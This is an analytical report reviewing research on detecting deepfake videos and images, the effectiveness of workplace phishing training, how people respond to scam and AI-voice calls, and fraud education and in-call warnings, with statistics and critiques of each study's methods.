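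In March 2026, Postiglione and colleagues compared how well software and people detect fake videos. They trained 32 detector designs on three collections of videos, which gave 95 working detectors. One group of 100 people judged videos from a set of YouTube footage, mostly of people facing the camera. Another 100 people judged videos from a second set. For that set, volunteers filmed everyday activities at home, such as drinking coffee or opening a closet, and the researchers swapped faces in copies of the videos. Half of each set was fake.

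| Who judged | YouTube videos | Home videos |
|---|---|---|
| Average person | 74.3% | 78.4% |
| Average detector | 61.0% | 53.7% |
| People's combined vote | 89.0% | 92.8% |
| Detectors' combined vote | 86.9% | 60.7% |
| People and detectors combined | 94.1% | 92.4% |

The detectors did little better than guessing on the home videos. They had been trained on other datasets, and poor lighting, turned heads and partly hidden faces were more common in the home videos than in the YouTube set. Every time the detectors' combined vote was confidently wrong about a home video, it had labelled a real video fake, whereas people's confident group errors were all deepfakes they took for real.

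The 78.4% may overstate how well people would detect a good impostor. Postiglione and colleagues made the home deepfakes with FaceFusion, a publicly available face-swapping program, to imitate what someone without technical skills might produce. They used five of its models, including the fastest one and an older, lower-quality one, and kept the swaps from all 500 videos instead of choosing the best. The volunteers moved around, which probably made convincing swaps harder, whereas a fraudster can sit still and face the camera. The viewers knew to look for fakes and had about 30 seconds of video to judge. Postiglione and colleagues acknowledge that professional deepfakes or newer generators could give different results.

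Combining several people's votes is more promising than relying on one person. About six people judged each video. Their combined vote, which gave more weight to accurate judges, was right far more often than the average person. A firm could have several employees review a suspicious recording, but an accounts clerk on a live call can't easily ask five colleagues to watch.

### The case for retraining

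Some researchers think training can keep up if course designers update it. Guo and colleagues built their list of flaws so that others could add to it as generators change. Dawel and colleagues argue that people and software together "may yet keep up". Eric Mah, who helped repeat their trial, says the online course could be offered to large numbers of people "for little cost".

The strongest evidence for updating training comes from Guo and colleagues' lessons on single generators. Each lesson had a one-to-three-minute video and five practice questions. Accuracy on single images rose from 82% to 94% after the GPT-5 lesson and from 89% to 97% after the Stable Diffusion lesson. Neither lesson significantly reduced accuracy on real faces.

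Everyone in those groups took a test on the generator they had just studied, but an employee looking at a profile photo doesn't know which generator made it, if any. Guo and colleagues' general course taught the flaws of all five generators, but people who took it got worse at judging Stable Diffusion faces. Their accuracy fell from 88% to 81%, mainly because they rejected more real photographs. Updating a course by adding to its list of flaws could therefore make it less useful.

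The cost of employees' time is modest. Giving 1,000 employees a ten-minute refresher every three months would take about 670 working hours a year. At $40 an hour, that is roughly $27,000, far less than the $243,000 that the UK energy company lost to a faked voice in 2019.

Keeping the course accurate is harder. To build their list, Guo and colleagues inspected 1,000 real and generated images. Five people labelled flaws, and another researcher checked the labels. They chose GPT-5 when they started in mid-2025, and their results appeared in October 2026. A training company could work faster, but it would still have to obtain new fakes, find flaws that ordinary people can see and check that the lesson doesn't make people reject real faces.

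Lessons can give people false confidence until they are updated for newer generators. Guo and colleagues' lessons on a single generator raised average confidence from 3.41 to 3.78 on a five-point scale. That increase is reasonable while fake images still contain the flaws people learned to spot, but a trainee who finds matching earrings on a GPT-5 face may take them as evidence that the person is real.

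It is also unclear how often people would need a refresher even if the fakes stayed the same. Guo and colleagues' trainees kept their skill for five months, but the advantage from Geissler and colleagues' best lesson had shrunk after two weeks, so an annual course might be too infrequent.

Refresher training can't help people detect a fake that looks no different from a genuine picture. Guo and colleagues accept that looking for flaws may not be enough as generators improve, and suggest that apps show a genuine picture beside a suspicious one. That could expose a poor imitation of a finance director whose photo is on file. It would do little against a good face swap, which would match the photo, or an invented investment adviser, who has no genuine photo to compare.

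## What workplace phishing training achieves

The trials of deepfake training described so far asked volunteers to judge pictures or clips, and none tested whether they later resisted a fraud at work. Three randomised trials of email phishing training, each covering more than 12,000 employees, did test people at work. Staff knew that their employer ran phishing tests, but not when the next one would arrive. These trials are the best evidence on what happens when a large employer tries to train its staff against deception.

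Phishing tests measure whether employees avoid fake emails more than whether they recognize them. An employee fails by clicking the link in a fake email and passes by not clicking it, whether she recognized it as fake, was too busy to read it or had no interest in the subject. None of the three trials counted how often training made staff ignore genuine emails, so a drop in clicks could come from better judgment or, as with Ana in the earlier example, only from more suspicion.

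### How employers deliver the training

Most large employers use two kinds of training. In the annual course, the personnel system assigns each employee a set of videos and quizzes, records when they finish, and assigns the course again a year later. Embedded phishing training works through simulated attacks:

1. The employer, or a company it pays, sends staff a fake phishing email. Each email has a lure, the story that is supposed to get the reader to act, such as a change to the holiday policy.
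2. Software records who clicks the link.
3. Anyone who clicks immediately sees a page saying that the email was a test and explaining how to recognise phishing.
4. Anyone who doesn't click gets no lesson. Some weeks later, the employer sends a new lure.

Phishing simulations are based on the idea that people learn best just after making a mistake. The US health department recommends annual courses and monthly simulations for medium-sized and large healthcare organisations.

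### Eight months at UC San Diego Health

*Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025) analysed the largest of the three trials, which covered 19,789 employees of UC San Diego Health, a university medical centre in California. The centre randomly divided staff into five groups of about 3,950 and sent each person one simulated phishing email a month for eight months in 2023. People in the control group who clicked saw only an error page. Those who clicked in the other four groups got a page of general tips, a general question-and-answer exercise, a page of tips about the email they had just clicked, or an exercise about that email, depending on their group.

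On average, the trained groups clicked 1.7 percentage points less often than the control group. After adjusting for the lure, the month and each person's earlier failures, Ho and colleagues estimate that training lowered the odds of clicking by 9.5% (95% confidence interval about 5% to 14%). The benefit is therefore probably real, but the lure had a much larger effect on clicking. Across all staff, 1.8% clicked on a request to reset an Outlook password and 30.8% on a notice about holiday policy.

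| Lure | Control group clicked | Trained groups clicked (average of four) |
|---|---|---|
| Outlook password reset | 1.6% | 1.9% |
| Account login problem | 3.4% | 1.1% |
| Benefits enrolment | 9.0% | 6.8% |
| Shared Microsoft document | 9.6% | 6.8% |
| Medical document on OneDrive | 9.9% | 9.1% |
| Docusign request | 11.1% | 10.0% |
| Building evacuation | 11.7% | 8.6% |
| Traffic ticket | 20.4% | 18.3% |
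| Dress code | 30.0% | 27.1% |
| Holiday policy | 31.0% | 30.8% |

The 1.7 points measure the programme's effect on the whole workforce, not a lesson's effect on someone who saw it. Across all five groups, 9.7% of staff had clicked at least once after the first month and 56% after the eighth, so in a typical month perhaps a third of the people in the trained groups had already seen a lesson. If lessons helped only those people, the lessons lowered their click rate by about five points. That would be a useful effect on individuals, but embedded training can't teach anyone before their first mistake, and hundreds of employees didn't make theirs until the eighth test email.

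The annual course showed no clear benefit. Staff who had taken it within the past month clicked about as often as those who had last taken it more than a year earlier. Everyone had to take the course, so there was no untrained group, and a course that protected people permanently would have produced the same result. Lasting protection is unlikely, though, because earlier studies cited by Ho and colleagues found that gains on security quizzes disappeared within five months, and in one case within a month.

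### Who finishes the lesson

Staff at UC San Diego Health paid little attention to the lessons. Over half of the sessions ended within ten seconds, and staff completed only 24% of them. They completed 23% of first lessons and 24% of later ones, so fatigue from repeated lessons alone doesn't explain the low rate.

Among people assigned to the interactive exercises, those who had completed one had 19% lower odds of clicking in a later test than those who hadn't. For someone with a 12% chance of clicking, that would lower the chance to about 10%. But while the centre chose at random who was offered an exercise, employees decided whether to finish it, and those who did may already have been more careful with email.

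Ho and colleagues give one reason to think the exercise itself helped. If people who finished it clicked less only because they were more careful, those who finished the pages of tips should have clicked less too, and they did not. However, finishing a page of tips took only a click on a button at the bottom, while finishing an exercise meant answering every question. Staff completed 24% to 33% of the tips pages and 16% to 24% of the exercises, so the people who finished exercises may have been more careful than those who finished tips pages. Ho and colleagues accept that whether the exercise itself helped is an open question.

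Each extra page of tips that people completed was associated with 18.5% higher odds of clicking a phishing link. Selection could also explain this result, since only people who keep failing tests get several pages.

### Training people before the test

*Anti-Phishing Training (Still) Does Not Work* (Rozema and Davis, 2025) avoided the problem of people skipping the lesson by studying a US-based financial technology firm where the course was compulsory and came before the phishing test. Staff were randomly assigned to video lectures with a quiz, to the same lectures followed by interactive exercises, or to no training until the study had ended. Each of the 12,511 people in the analysis then received one simulated phishing email within three months.

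| Group | People | Clicked | Reported the email |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 462 | 9.8% | 8.9% |
| Lectures | 6,023 | 10.6% | 9.5% |
| Lectures and exercises | 6,026 | 10.4% | 9.9% |

Neither difference was significant (p = 0.450 for clicks and p = 0.417 for reports). But the untrained group was small, because the firm had to train most employees that year to comply with regulations. A 95% confidence interval calculated from the table runs from about two points fewer clicks among trained staff to 3.5 points more. The trial therefore makes a large benefit unlikely, but it can't rule out a benefit of 1.7 points, as in San Diego.

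Rozema and Davis analysed only the 89% of recruits who completed the study. *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* (2026) recommends that phishing trials publish a diagram showing how many people were assigned, trained and analysed, because dropouts can distort the result. Excluding people who never finished the course would probably have made training look better, but Rozema and Davis still found no benefit.

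The firm's security staff rated the difficulty of the 19 test emails using the Phish Scale, developed by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The first part of the scale covers cues, which are visible signs of fraud such as spelling mistakes, odd formatting or a suspicious link. The second part is premise alignment, or how well the email's story fits the messages that employees normally receive. An email is harder to detect when it has fewer cues and a more familiar story.

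Staff clicked on 7.0% of the easy lures, 8.7% of the medium ones and 15.0% of the hard ones. An employer could halve its click rate by switching from hard lures to easy ones, even if staff learned nothing. Rozema and Davis warn that a firm aiming for a click rate of, say, 2% may reach it with tests that don't resemble serious attacks.

There is slight evidence that training helped more with hard lures than with easy ones. Its effect was about nine percentage points more favourable on hard lures, and both kinds of course showed this pattern. If medium lures behaved like easy ones, the overall figures imply that trained staff clicked roughly five points less on hard lures and four points more on easy ones. It is hard to see why training would make people worse at spotting obvious frauds, and only about 170 untrained people can have received a hard lure, so the pattern may be due to chance.

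### Lessons, reminders and warnings

In the third large trial, embedded lessons seemed to do harm. *Phishing in Organizations* (Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun, 2022) reports on a large company whose business ranged from logistics to finance. The company sent eight simulated phishing emails to each of 14,733 employees over 15 months. A randomly chosen half saw a lesson page, which they could close, if they entered a password or took another dangerous step. That half clicked 3,593 times, or on about 6.1% of the emails, compared with 3,087 times, or about 5.2%, for the half without lessons.

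Lain and colleagues suggest that the page gave people a false sense of security. In a survey after the trial, 43% of those who remembered the page said it had made them feel safe, and 40% agreed that the company was protecting them from bad emails. But only 151 of the 1,000 people invited completed the survey, and because their answers were anonymous, the researchers couldn't check whether people who felt safe clicked more.

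*Breaking Bad Email Habits* (Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern in the records of 19,341 university employees and 17 simulated campaigns. People who clicked on one test clicked on the next 20% of the time, compared with 9% of those who hadn't clicked. Most of that gap came from lasting differences between people. After adjusting for these, the study estimates that a click and the lesson after it raised the chance of clicking next time by 1.4 to 7.1 percentage points. But everyone who clicked was sent to a lesson, so the records can't show what they would have done without one.

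Lesson design seemed to matter. The increase almost vanished after lessons that used emotion or rules of thumb and also urged people to report suspicious emails. The common format of marking up the warning signs in the email seemed to make things slightly worse. But the university paired each lesson with one email, so differences between the emails may explain part of the difference in results.

Lain and other colleagues ran a second trial, published in 2024, with 4,554 employees. According to Ho and colleagues, lessons reduced clicks slightly this time, but an email that only warned staff of consequences if they failed future tests worked just as well. Making the lesson compulsory or rewarding good results didn't make it more effective.

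If a reminder works as well as a lesson, most of the benefit probably comes from making people think about phishing rather than from teaching them its signs. That would also explain why lessons in San Diego could help people who looked at them for only a few seconds. Ten seconds is enough time to learn that the email was a test, but too little to study a list of warning signs.

Warning banners were far more effective than lessons in the 2022 trial. Employees whose test emails carried a short banner saying that the message looked suspicious clicked 1,427 times, compared with 3,964 times in an equal-sized group without banners. The difference between the short banner and a more detailed one was not statistically significant. These figures probably overstate the benefit of banners, because the company put them only on its own test emails. A real filter would also flag some genuine messages and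 miss some fraudulent ones, and staff might learn to ignore the banners.

### Studies that report large gains

Many other studies conclude that phishing training works. In laboratory experiments, trained volunteers score higher on security quizzes and sort emails more accurately. In one experiment, the volunteers spent 15 minutes on the training. These experiments show that people can learn to recognise phishing when they pay attention, but few of the employees in San Diego paid attention.

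The workplace studies with the biggest improvements had no untrained comparison group. In *Evaluating Organizational Phishing Awareness Training on an Enterprise Scale*, Hillman, Harel and Toch (2023) sent three rounds of test emails to nearly 5,000 staff at an Israeli financial institution. The click rate fell from 25% to 13% and then 7%, while the share of people who reported the email rose from 8% to 18%.

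Much of the fall in clicks came from the choice of emails. In the first round, about two-thirds of staff received personalised lures, such as an offer of a holiday gift, and 32% of them clicked, compared with 10% of those who received the general lure. In the third round, only about a third of staff got a personalised lure. If the first round had used that mix, its click rate would have been about 18% instead of 25%, so the mix alone accounts for roughly seven points of the 18-point fall. The third-round lures may also have been less tempting in themselves. The rise in reporting is more encouraging, but staff could have been learning to recognise the tests.

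Hillman and colleagues also compared lessons sent 2, 7 or 14 days before a test and found no consistent advantage for recent training. Those comparisons covered only 76 people in one round and 218 in the next.

Tóth, Dubniczky and colleagues (2025), in *Sustaining Cyber Awareness*, report a similar success with compulsory lessons. They followed more than 1,300 employees at 20 European companies for a year. The share of test emails that led to an unsafe action fell from 8.5% in January to an average of 4.2% in the last quarter. Again, there was no untrained comparison group, and failure rates for different emails ranged from 0% to 36%.

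Tóth and colleagues also report that about 70% of people who fell for one email never fell for another, and they credit the feedback. But most people would avoid a second mistake even if they learned nothing. The average failure rate in the study was 5.1%. If every employee had that same chance of failing each of ten tests, 78% of those who failed any would fail only one.

A comparison with new employees is more favourable to training. During hiring periods, new staff made up less than 10% of the workforce but about 25% of the failures, so they failed at least three times as often as their colleagues. Their colleagues' earlier training may explain some of that difference, but new staff also know less about what the company's ordinary emails look like.

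The study compares its final click rate with an industry average of 4.1% for companies with training programmes. That average comes from KnowBe4, which sells such training, and it can't show how those companies would have done without training.

At least one favourable trial had an untrained control group. This 2017 experiment by Jensen and colleagues, listed by Hydari and colleagues, tested mindfulness-based training, which teaches people to pause and think about the request in a message instead of checking for particular signs. That habit could also help with phone calls, since it doesn't depend on hearing a flaw in the voice.

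Hillman and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 48 papers which found that people clicked on 24% of phishing emails on average. That figure measures how often people fall for phishing in field experiments, not whether training helps.

### Messages written by AI

Language models can write phishing emails without the spelling mistakes and clumsy phrasing that courses teach people to notice, so these emails have few cues on the Phish Scale. If the model also has information about the reader's job, it can fit the story closely to that job, which makes the email hard to detect on both parts of the scale. For this reason, Rozema and Davis question whether the scale will remain useful.

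*Assessing Spear-Phishing Website Generation in Large Language Model Coding Agents* (2026) describes a field study of about 9,000 people at a large university. AI-written emails that appeared to come from inside the university were as effective as those written by communications professionals. *A Lightweight Defense Mechanism against Next Generation of Phishing Emails* (2026), which appears to describe the same study, says that people who had fallen for earlier campaigns were two to three times as susceptible to the AI-written emails, even after awareness training. This compares previous victims with other staff, rather than trained people with untrained ones, so it doesn't show that the training failed.

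In the user study in *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026), one group gave AI-written emails an average realism score of 4.17, while another gave real phishing emails 3.77. The more personalised an AI-written email seemed, the less suspicious people found it. However, participants were rating examples rather than handling email in their own inboxes.

These studies show that AI-written phishing can be convincing, but they don't show whether training protects people from it. The three large randomised trials used emails from training vendors or human experts. The closest evidence is Rozema and Davis's result for hard lures, which is uncertain. They call for research on whether training can prepare people for AI-written attacks.

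### Reporting as a defence

Employees can protect one another even if training barely changes how often they click on phishing links. When one person reports a phishing email, the security team can delete the other copies and block the link, so only one recipient needs to spot it.

Suppose each recipient has a 10% chance of reporting a phishing email, close to the rate in Rozema and Davis's trial. If 50 people receive it and decide independently, there is a 99.5% chance that at least one will report it, compared with 10% if only one person receives it.

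Staff can also report phishing quickly. After Lain and colleagues added a reporting button to the company's email program, about 10% of the reports of test emails came within five minutes of delivery, and 30% to 40% within half an hour. Staff kept reporting throughout the 15 months, and those told they had correctly identified a phishing email later reported more. In the last five months, the reports would have exposed 252 real phishing campaigns, totaling 28,830 emails.

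On average, 68% of reports were accurate, or 79% if spam counts as worth reporting. But most of the accurate reports were of the company's own test emails. Of the 7,191 reports of other emails, roughly half were of harmless messages, a third were of spam, and at most 18% were of messages that could have been phishing or malware. The false alarms caused little trouble because software sorted most of the reports, leaving the IT department to decide about 1.5 cases a day for the 21,000 employees who had the reporting button.

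Reporting a phishing email can prevent damage only if the report comes early enough. Rozema and Davis found that the first report came before the first click for nine of the 17 test emails that received both. The typical lead in those nine cases was about half an hour, so a security team would probably need an automatic response to make use of it. They found no significant evidence that training produced earlier reports. The first report came before the first click for 67% of the emails in the untrained group, 75% in the lecture group and 29% in the group that also did exercises, but each figure is based on only a few emails.

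### What carries over to voice and video

As with phishing tests, an employer that tests its staff with cloned-voice calls will need an untrained comparison group and calls of similar difficulty. Otherwise, it could mistake the effect of an easier script for the effect of training. If it trains only the people who fall for a call, everyone else will stay untrained until their first mistake.

The size of the benefit is harder to predict because none of these trials included a phone or video call. An employee can put off dealing with an email, while a caller expects an immediate answer and can respond to doubts. On the other hand, clicking a link takes a second, whereas sending money usually takes several steps, and the employee can stop at any of them. A 30% click rate therefore doesn't mean that 30% of staff would pay a fake finance director.

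The trials also left out some of the scenarios that matter most for AI impersonation. Rozema and Davis excluded family emergencies and other distressing lures to protect staff. The company that worked with Lain and colleagues cancelled a simulated fraud in the chief executive's name because it caused confusion. The trials therefore provide little evidence about how training affects people who think their boss or their child is asking for help.

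Reporting probably protects people less from calls than from mass emails. A fraudster who clones a finance director's voice may ring only one accounts clerk, so no colleague will have received the same call and reported it first. Reporting could still help if the fraudster tries several people in turn and the firm warns the others quickly.

The weak results also apply mainly to lessons in recognising suspicious messages. The trials did not test teaching clerks to ring back before changing a supplier's bank details, so they are not evidence against it. Employers could test callback training much as UC San Diego Health tested its lessons, by randomly choosing which staff practise callbacks, placing simulated calls to everyone and counting how many in each group ring back.

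## How people respond to scam calls and what fraud education changes

People on the phone have to decide whether to do what the caller asks, and they can decide this without settling whether the caller is genuine. Their decision depends on what they stand to lose as well as on what they believe.

### Why people comply with calls they doubt

Suppose a father hears what sounds like his daughter, who says she has been hurt abroad and needs $5,000 before a hospital will operate. If he pays a fraudster, he loses the money, M. If he refuses and the call is real, he suffers a much larger loss, L. If p is the chance he gives to the call being genuine, refusing costs him pL on average and paying costs him (1 − p)M, so paying looks better whenever

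p > M ÷ (M + L)

If he would give $500,000 to spare her, the threshold is about 1%, so he would still pay even if he were 95% sure that the call was a fraud. People don't do this calculation with a crying child on the line, but it helps explain why they voice suspicion of a scam call and then comply, as they did in earlier work cited by Bhatti and colleagues. A course in recognising voices would change his decision only if it left him more than 99% certain that the call was a fraud.

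The calculation allows only two choices, but people can also check whether a call is genuine. This usually takes little effort, which is why fraudsters insist that there is no time for it.

A caller who poses as an official can make it seem like an offence to check his story. *SCRIPTMIND* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) analysed 571 Korean cases in which callers posed as prosecutors. The caller says that police have found bank accounts in the target's name at a crime scene, and that the target must prove he is a victim and not an accomplice. The target must not discuss the case with anyone, and he must take the call somewhere quiet because a third person's voice would make the recording worthless as evidence. Each instruction has an official-sounding reason, and together they keep the target away from anyone who might tell him to hang up.

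People can also refuse a caller's request without noticing anything false. In interviews for *The use of IT-safety and coping measures against cybercrimes among older adults*, Hong Kong residents described rules for doing this. One person advised hanging up on any caller who asks you to guess who they are, because friends rarely do that. Another refused to give a name and identity card number to a caller announcing a lottery prize, reasoning that the organisers of a real draw would already have the name. Both rules would work against a perfect voice clone. Such rules can also lead people to reject legitimate calls. A third person hung up on a caller from "the government" who may have been genuine.

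Researchers disagree about which appeals work best in scams. *An Analysis of the Impact of Psychological Factors and Techniques* (2026) reports that authority was the least persuasive appeal in phishing emails, although earlier studies had ranked it among the most persuasive. Fear worked best in text messages, and greed worked best in emails tailored to the recipient. Scam calls succeeded only 6.6% of the time, compared with 48.3% for phishing emails, and distrust was the most common reason people gave for refusing the calls. The percentages for individual emotions appear to come from groups of only about 12 answers, so the ranking could easily change in a larger study.

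### What people say they would do

The survey of 4,100 US adults by Heiding and colleagues is large enough to compare scam stories, including a problem with a Mastercard or Gmail account, an appeal for donations, a police call about a grandmother, and a sister in distress. The overall compliance rate of 16.5% includes people who answered "unsure" as well as "yes", so the share who firmly agreed was smaller.

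The caller's story mattered a good deal. *AI voice phishing performs on par with human scammers*, the team's own summary, reports that 36.1% of people would or might have helped the sister, whose voice was an ElevenLabs clone. The odds of compliance with her story were 5.3 times those for the Mastercard story, which implies a compliance rate of about 10% for the latter. A human voice asking for a donation got 32.6%, nearly as much as the sister, so fear for a relative isn't the only strong appeal. But being unsure whether to give to a charity is weaker evidence that someone was deceived than being unsure whether to help a sister in an emergency.

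These stated intentions could be too low, because participants heard a stranger playing a sister rather than their own sister, or too high, because they had no money at stake.

Heiding and colleagues think AI voices are dangerous mainly because they make scam calls cheaper, not because they are especially persuasive. They estimate that calls made by a person paid US wages would lose $27 an hour, while calls using Sesame or ElevenLabs voices would earn $1 to $3 an hour. Building the system would take an engineer about 260 hours and cost roughly $16,120. One line calling day and night would recover that cost in 226 days with ElevenLabs and 655 days with Sesame.

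Software can hold many conversations at once, and if 100 lines each earned the same profit, the ElevenLabs system would pay for itself in just over two days. The estimate is weak on income because nobody in the survey paid anything. The comparison with US wages is also of little use for judging call centres in countries where labour is much cheaper.

### What people did on real calls

Two field studies recorded what people did when they didn't know that researchers were calling. Both predate current voice systems.

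For *Users Really Do Answer Telephone Scams* (2019), Tu, Doupé and colleagues made automated calls to 3,000 staff phones at Arizona State University in March 2017. In recorded messages, they posed as the US tax authority or an invented university payroll office and asked people to press 1 and then enter the last four digits of their Social Security number, which identity thieves can use.

Of the 3,000 people, 148 (4.9%) entered at least one digit. Tu and colleagues subtract 37 who said afterwards that the call hadn't convinced them, and count the remaining 111 (3.7%) as possibly tricked. They didn't record the digits, and some of these people may have entered false ones. Most calls reached voicemail, though, so the rate was much higher among people who heard the message. Of the 256 who pressed 1 to continue, 58% then entered digits.

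The caller's supposed identity made the largest difference. Calls supposedly from the payroll office may have tricked 39 of 600 people, compared with 3 of 600 for calls supposedly from the tax authority. Threats may have tricked 23 of 600 people, slightly more than the 19 of 600 for rewards. A recorded human voice may have tricked 6 of 300 people and a synthetic voice 2 of 300, a difference that could be due to chance.

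In their abstract, Tu and colleagues name faked caller ID as the factor with a significant effect, but their test doesn't support that. When the payroll office's name appeared on the screen, 10.3% were possibly tricked, compared with 7.0% when only a number appeared (p = 0.147). The university context clearly helped the fraud. The displayed name may have helped too, but the trial was too small to tell.

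Another 112 people called back the number on their phone and reached the same recording. Calling back feels like checking, but it did not verify who had called because the number was the caller's own.

In late 2021, Yu, Mottola and colleagues tested 644 older people around Chicago, whose average age was 86 (*Vulnerability of Older Adults to Government Impersonation Scams*, 2023). The researchers used letters, emails and a live human caller to tell them that an invented agency, the "US Retirement Protection Task Force", had seen unusual activity on their benefits file.

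Yu and colleagues report that 16.4% of the 644 people they tried to reach engaged without scepticism or gave information. This measures something different from Heiding and colleagues' 16.5%, because it includes 441 people who never spoke to the agent. About half of the 186 who picked up the phone responded in this way, as did 12 of the 17 who rang the agency themselves.

This category includes anyone who talked to the agent without raising doubts, so not all of these people would have lost money. About 12% of the full sample (roughly 38% of those who spoke to the agent) gave personal information, and close to 5% (roughly 15% of those who spoke) gave the last four digits of their Social Security number.

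Dementia doesn't explain the result, since 91 of the 106 people in this category didn't have it. People in the category scored lower on scam awareness than both the sceptical people and those who never engaged. Education might therefore help, but other differences that go along with awareness could explain the result instead. The most common protection in the study was not answering the phone.

No comparably large test of cloned voices on unsuspecting people seems to have followed. *You Creep! It Really Worked!* (2025) comes closest to a family emergency fraud. Its calls used cloned voices of relatives and friends and appeared to come from those people's own numbers. The researchers found the combination highly persuasive, but 14 participants were too few to estimate how often it would work. Reuters' *We set out to craft a phishing scam* describes a newer test that used AI-written emails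 instead of calls. About 11% of the 108 older volunteers clicked.

### Instructions before a call from an AI system

The largest experiment with live AI callers used role-play. Figueiredo, Carvalho and colleagues (2024), in *On the Feasibility of Fully AI-automated Vishing Attacks*, asked 240 people to act as a company secretary and take three calls each. Two callers wanted public information. The third, who might pose as an IT specialist, tried to get a password, a Social Security number or the chief executive's direct phone number, all invented. Nobody told the participants beforehand that the callers were AI.

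Four groups of 60 received increasingly explicit instructions. The counts below come from the team's breakdown of the failed attempts.

| Instructions | Gave the information | Refused | Put the caller off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Be professional | 46 | 6 | 6 |
| Also, don't give confidential information to unknown callers | 35 | 5 | 16 |
| Also, examples of what to protect | 23 | 25 | 11 |
| Also, the company has already suffered such attacks | 20 | 25 | 15 |

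Each row leaves out a few people who gave false information or encountered a software fault. Disclosure fell from 77% in the first group to 33% in the last. A general rule mostly led people to put the caller off, while a list of protected items led many more to refuse outright. Telling people about earlier attacks added little, since the last two groups differed by only three disclosures.

The result is encouraging because none of the instructions were about how the voice sounded. The 48 people who put the caller off said they lacked the authority to help, and offered to pass the call to a colleague or asked for an email to the company's general address. A clerk can give that answer without deciding whether the caller is honest.

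But a third of the best-prepared group still gave the information away minutes after hearing that they shouldn't. The team also ran the four groups one after another instead of assigning people at random, so other differences between the groups may have contributed to the results. The experiment can't show whether people would remember the rule months later, or follow it when the caller sounds like their own manager.

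Figueiredo and colleagues also found that longer calls succeeded less often, and they suggest that more time gives people more chances to notice the fraud. A simpler explanation is that they had told the AI system to end each call once it succeeded, which made successful calls shorter. The finding therefore doesn't show that keeping a fraudster talking protects people.

### What fraud education changes

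Much of the best evidence on fraud education concerns investments. *Can educational interventions reduce susceptibility to financial fraud?* (Burke, Kieffer and colleagues, 2022) found that short online lessons, as text or video, made a representative sample of US adults less susceptible to fraud. The benefit lasted at least three months if people received a reminder, a detail given in the team's 2021 working paper, but faded otherwise. FINRA, the US brokerage regulator whose foundation worked on the study, concludes that people need repeated exposure to fraud education.

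Burke and colleagues tested whether people could recognise a fraudulent investment offer, according to a 2021 summary by the team. The benefit of fraud education may not be the same size for calls, because an investor can take a week to consider an offer and someone whose grandson seems to be in a police cell can't. The benefit also faded over time, and this probably applies to calls too, since people can't use a lesson they have forgotten.

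*Do Awareness Campaigns Reduce Financial Fraud?* describes an experiment in which volunteers phoned 895 people whom the US Postal Inspection Service had identified as fraud victims. The volunteers warned some of them about one fraud, warned others about a different fraud, and asked a control group questions about television. Two or four weeks later, callers tried a mock version of the first fraud on all three groups.

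Both warnings made people less susceptible. People warned about the exact fraud were more likely to refuse outright instead of just sounding sceptical, but their advantage seemed to shrink over time, while the warning about a different fraud remained effective. A family told only about fake kidnappings might be well prepared for that call this month and less prepared next year. This trial is unusually informative because it measured what people did on a later call, when nobody had asked them to look for a fraud.

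Heiding and colleagues recommend teaching people to recognise manipulation rather than AI-generated speech. In *ShieldUp!*, Roy, G and Mukherjee (2025) tested that idea with 3,000 people in India. A randomly chosen third played a 15-minute phone game about tactics such as false urgency, claims of authority and small requests that grow into large ones. Another third watched awareness videos and read safety tips, and the rest played an unrelated game. Everyone then judged five scams and five genuine situations.

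People who had played the scam game recognised more scams than either of the other groups. Both they and the people who had watched the videos also became more suspicious of genuine offers, such as cashback rewards. After 21 days the extra suspicion had gone, but the improvement in recognising scams remained. This is a better result than most deepfake courses have produced. However, the team planned to recontact only the two groups that had received some education, so people who had received none might also have improved by the later test.

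Other trials are less favourable. The lessons in *Spot the Scam* (2026) made younger and older adults more likely to call an email a scam but no better at telling scams from honest messages. *People Can Spot a Scam After Seeing Fakes*, from the Center for Retirement Research at Boston College, describes a comparison of four online courses on impostor scams, involving more than 1,000 people. Only the course that had people judge simulated scam emails worked.

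Deng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Experiencer, Helper, or Observer*, tested practice against an AI impostor by text chat. They divided 144 older adults in China into four groups, all of which received written learning material. One group also chatted with a language model playing a scammer, a second tried to talk a simulated victim out of a scam, and a third read a scam conversation. The control group received only the written material.

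People who had faced the scammer or advised the victim identified more signs of fraud than the control group. Those who had advised the victim also did better than those who had only read a conversation, perhaps because they had to put the reasons for refusing into their own words. But none of these differences appeared at the follow-up, and the test measured whether people recognized the tactics, not whether they would refuse.

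No published randomised trial seems to have trained people with simulated AI phone calls and then tested them on a later call. Figueiredo and colleagues suggest using their system for awareness courses, but didn't test that use. A training company's report that fewer employees fail its third simulated call than its first is poor evidence that the training works, for the same reasons as the phishing studies without an untrained group. Such a report also leaves out the genuine callers whom staff turned away.

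### Warnings during the call

If people forget what they learned, software could warn them during a call. Kim and colleagues built a system that uses the call's transcript to classify whether the conversation is a scam and predict what the scammer will say next. Because it uses only the words, a more realistic voice wouldn't make it less accurate.

Kim and colleagues played a scripted call from a fake prosecutor to 90 Korean adults in three groups of 30. One group saw warnings with predictions throughout the call, another saw a single warning when the caller asked for bank details, and the third saw no warnings. After each stage, participants rated the caller from 1 (clearly an investigator) to 7 (clearly a scammer).

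| Stage of the call | Repeated warnings | One warning | No warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caller describes a fake case | 5.63 | 5.40 | 5.07 |
| Caller links the target to it | 5.60 | 4.77 | 4.80 |
| Caller sets up a recorded interview | 4.63 | 3.87 | 4.13 |
| Caller asks for bank details | 6.27 | 6.00 | 5.23 |
| Caller announces a summons | 5.73 | 5.63 | 4.43 |

The three groups differed significantly only in the last two stages. Kim and colleagues found no significant difference between a single warning and no warning, and conclude that repeated warnings work better than a single one. But the single warning came at the fourth stage, so it couldn't have affected the first three. By the final stage, people who had seen it were on average almost as suspicious as those who had seen repeated warnings, and 1.2 points more suspicious than those who had seen none. A simple test calculated from the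 published averages and spreads gives p ≈ 0.02 for that last difference, without correction for multiple comparisons. One well-timed warning may therefore provide most of the benefit of repeated warnings.

The predictions may also have had less effect than they seem to, because each one appeared with a police logo, an alarm tone and a message that the call was a scam. The researchers showed only predictions they judged accurate, whereas a real system would sometimes be wrong, and a target who noticed might stop trusting it.

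Even without any warning, suspicion rose by about a point when the caller asked for bank details. The request is a strong clue. But by then the caller had spent three stages lowering the target's suspicion, and the participants knew from the start that the call might be a scam. They also only rated the caller and didn't have to decide whether to hang up.

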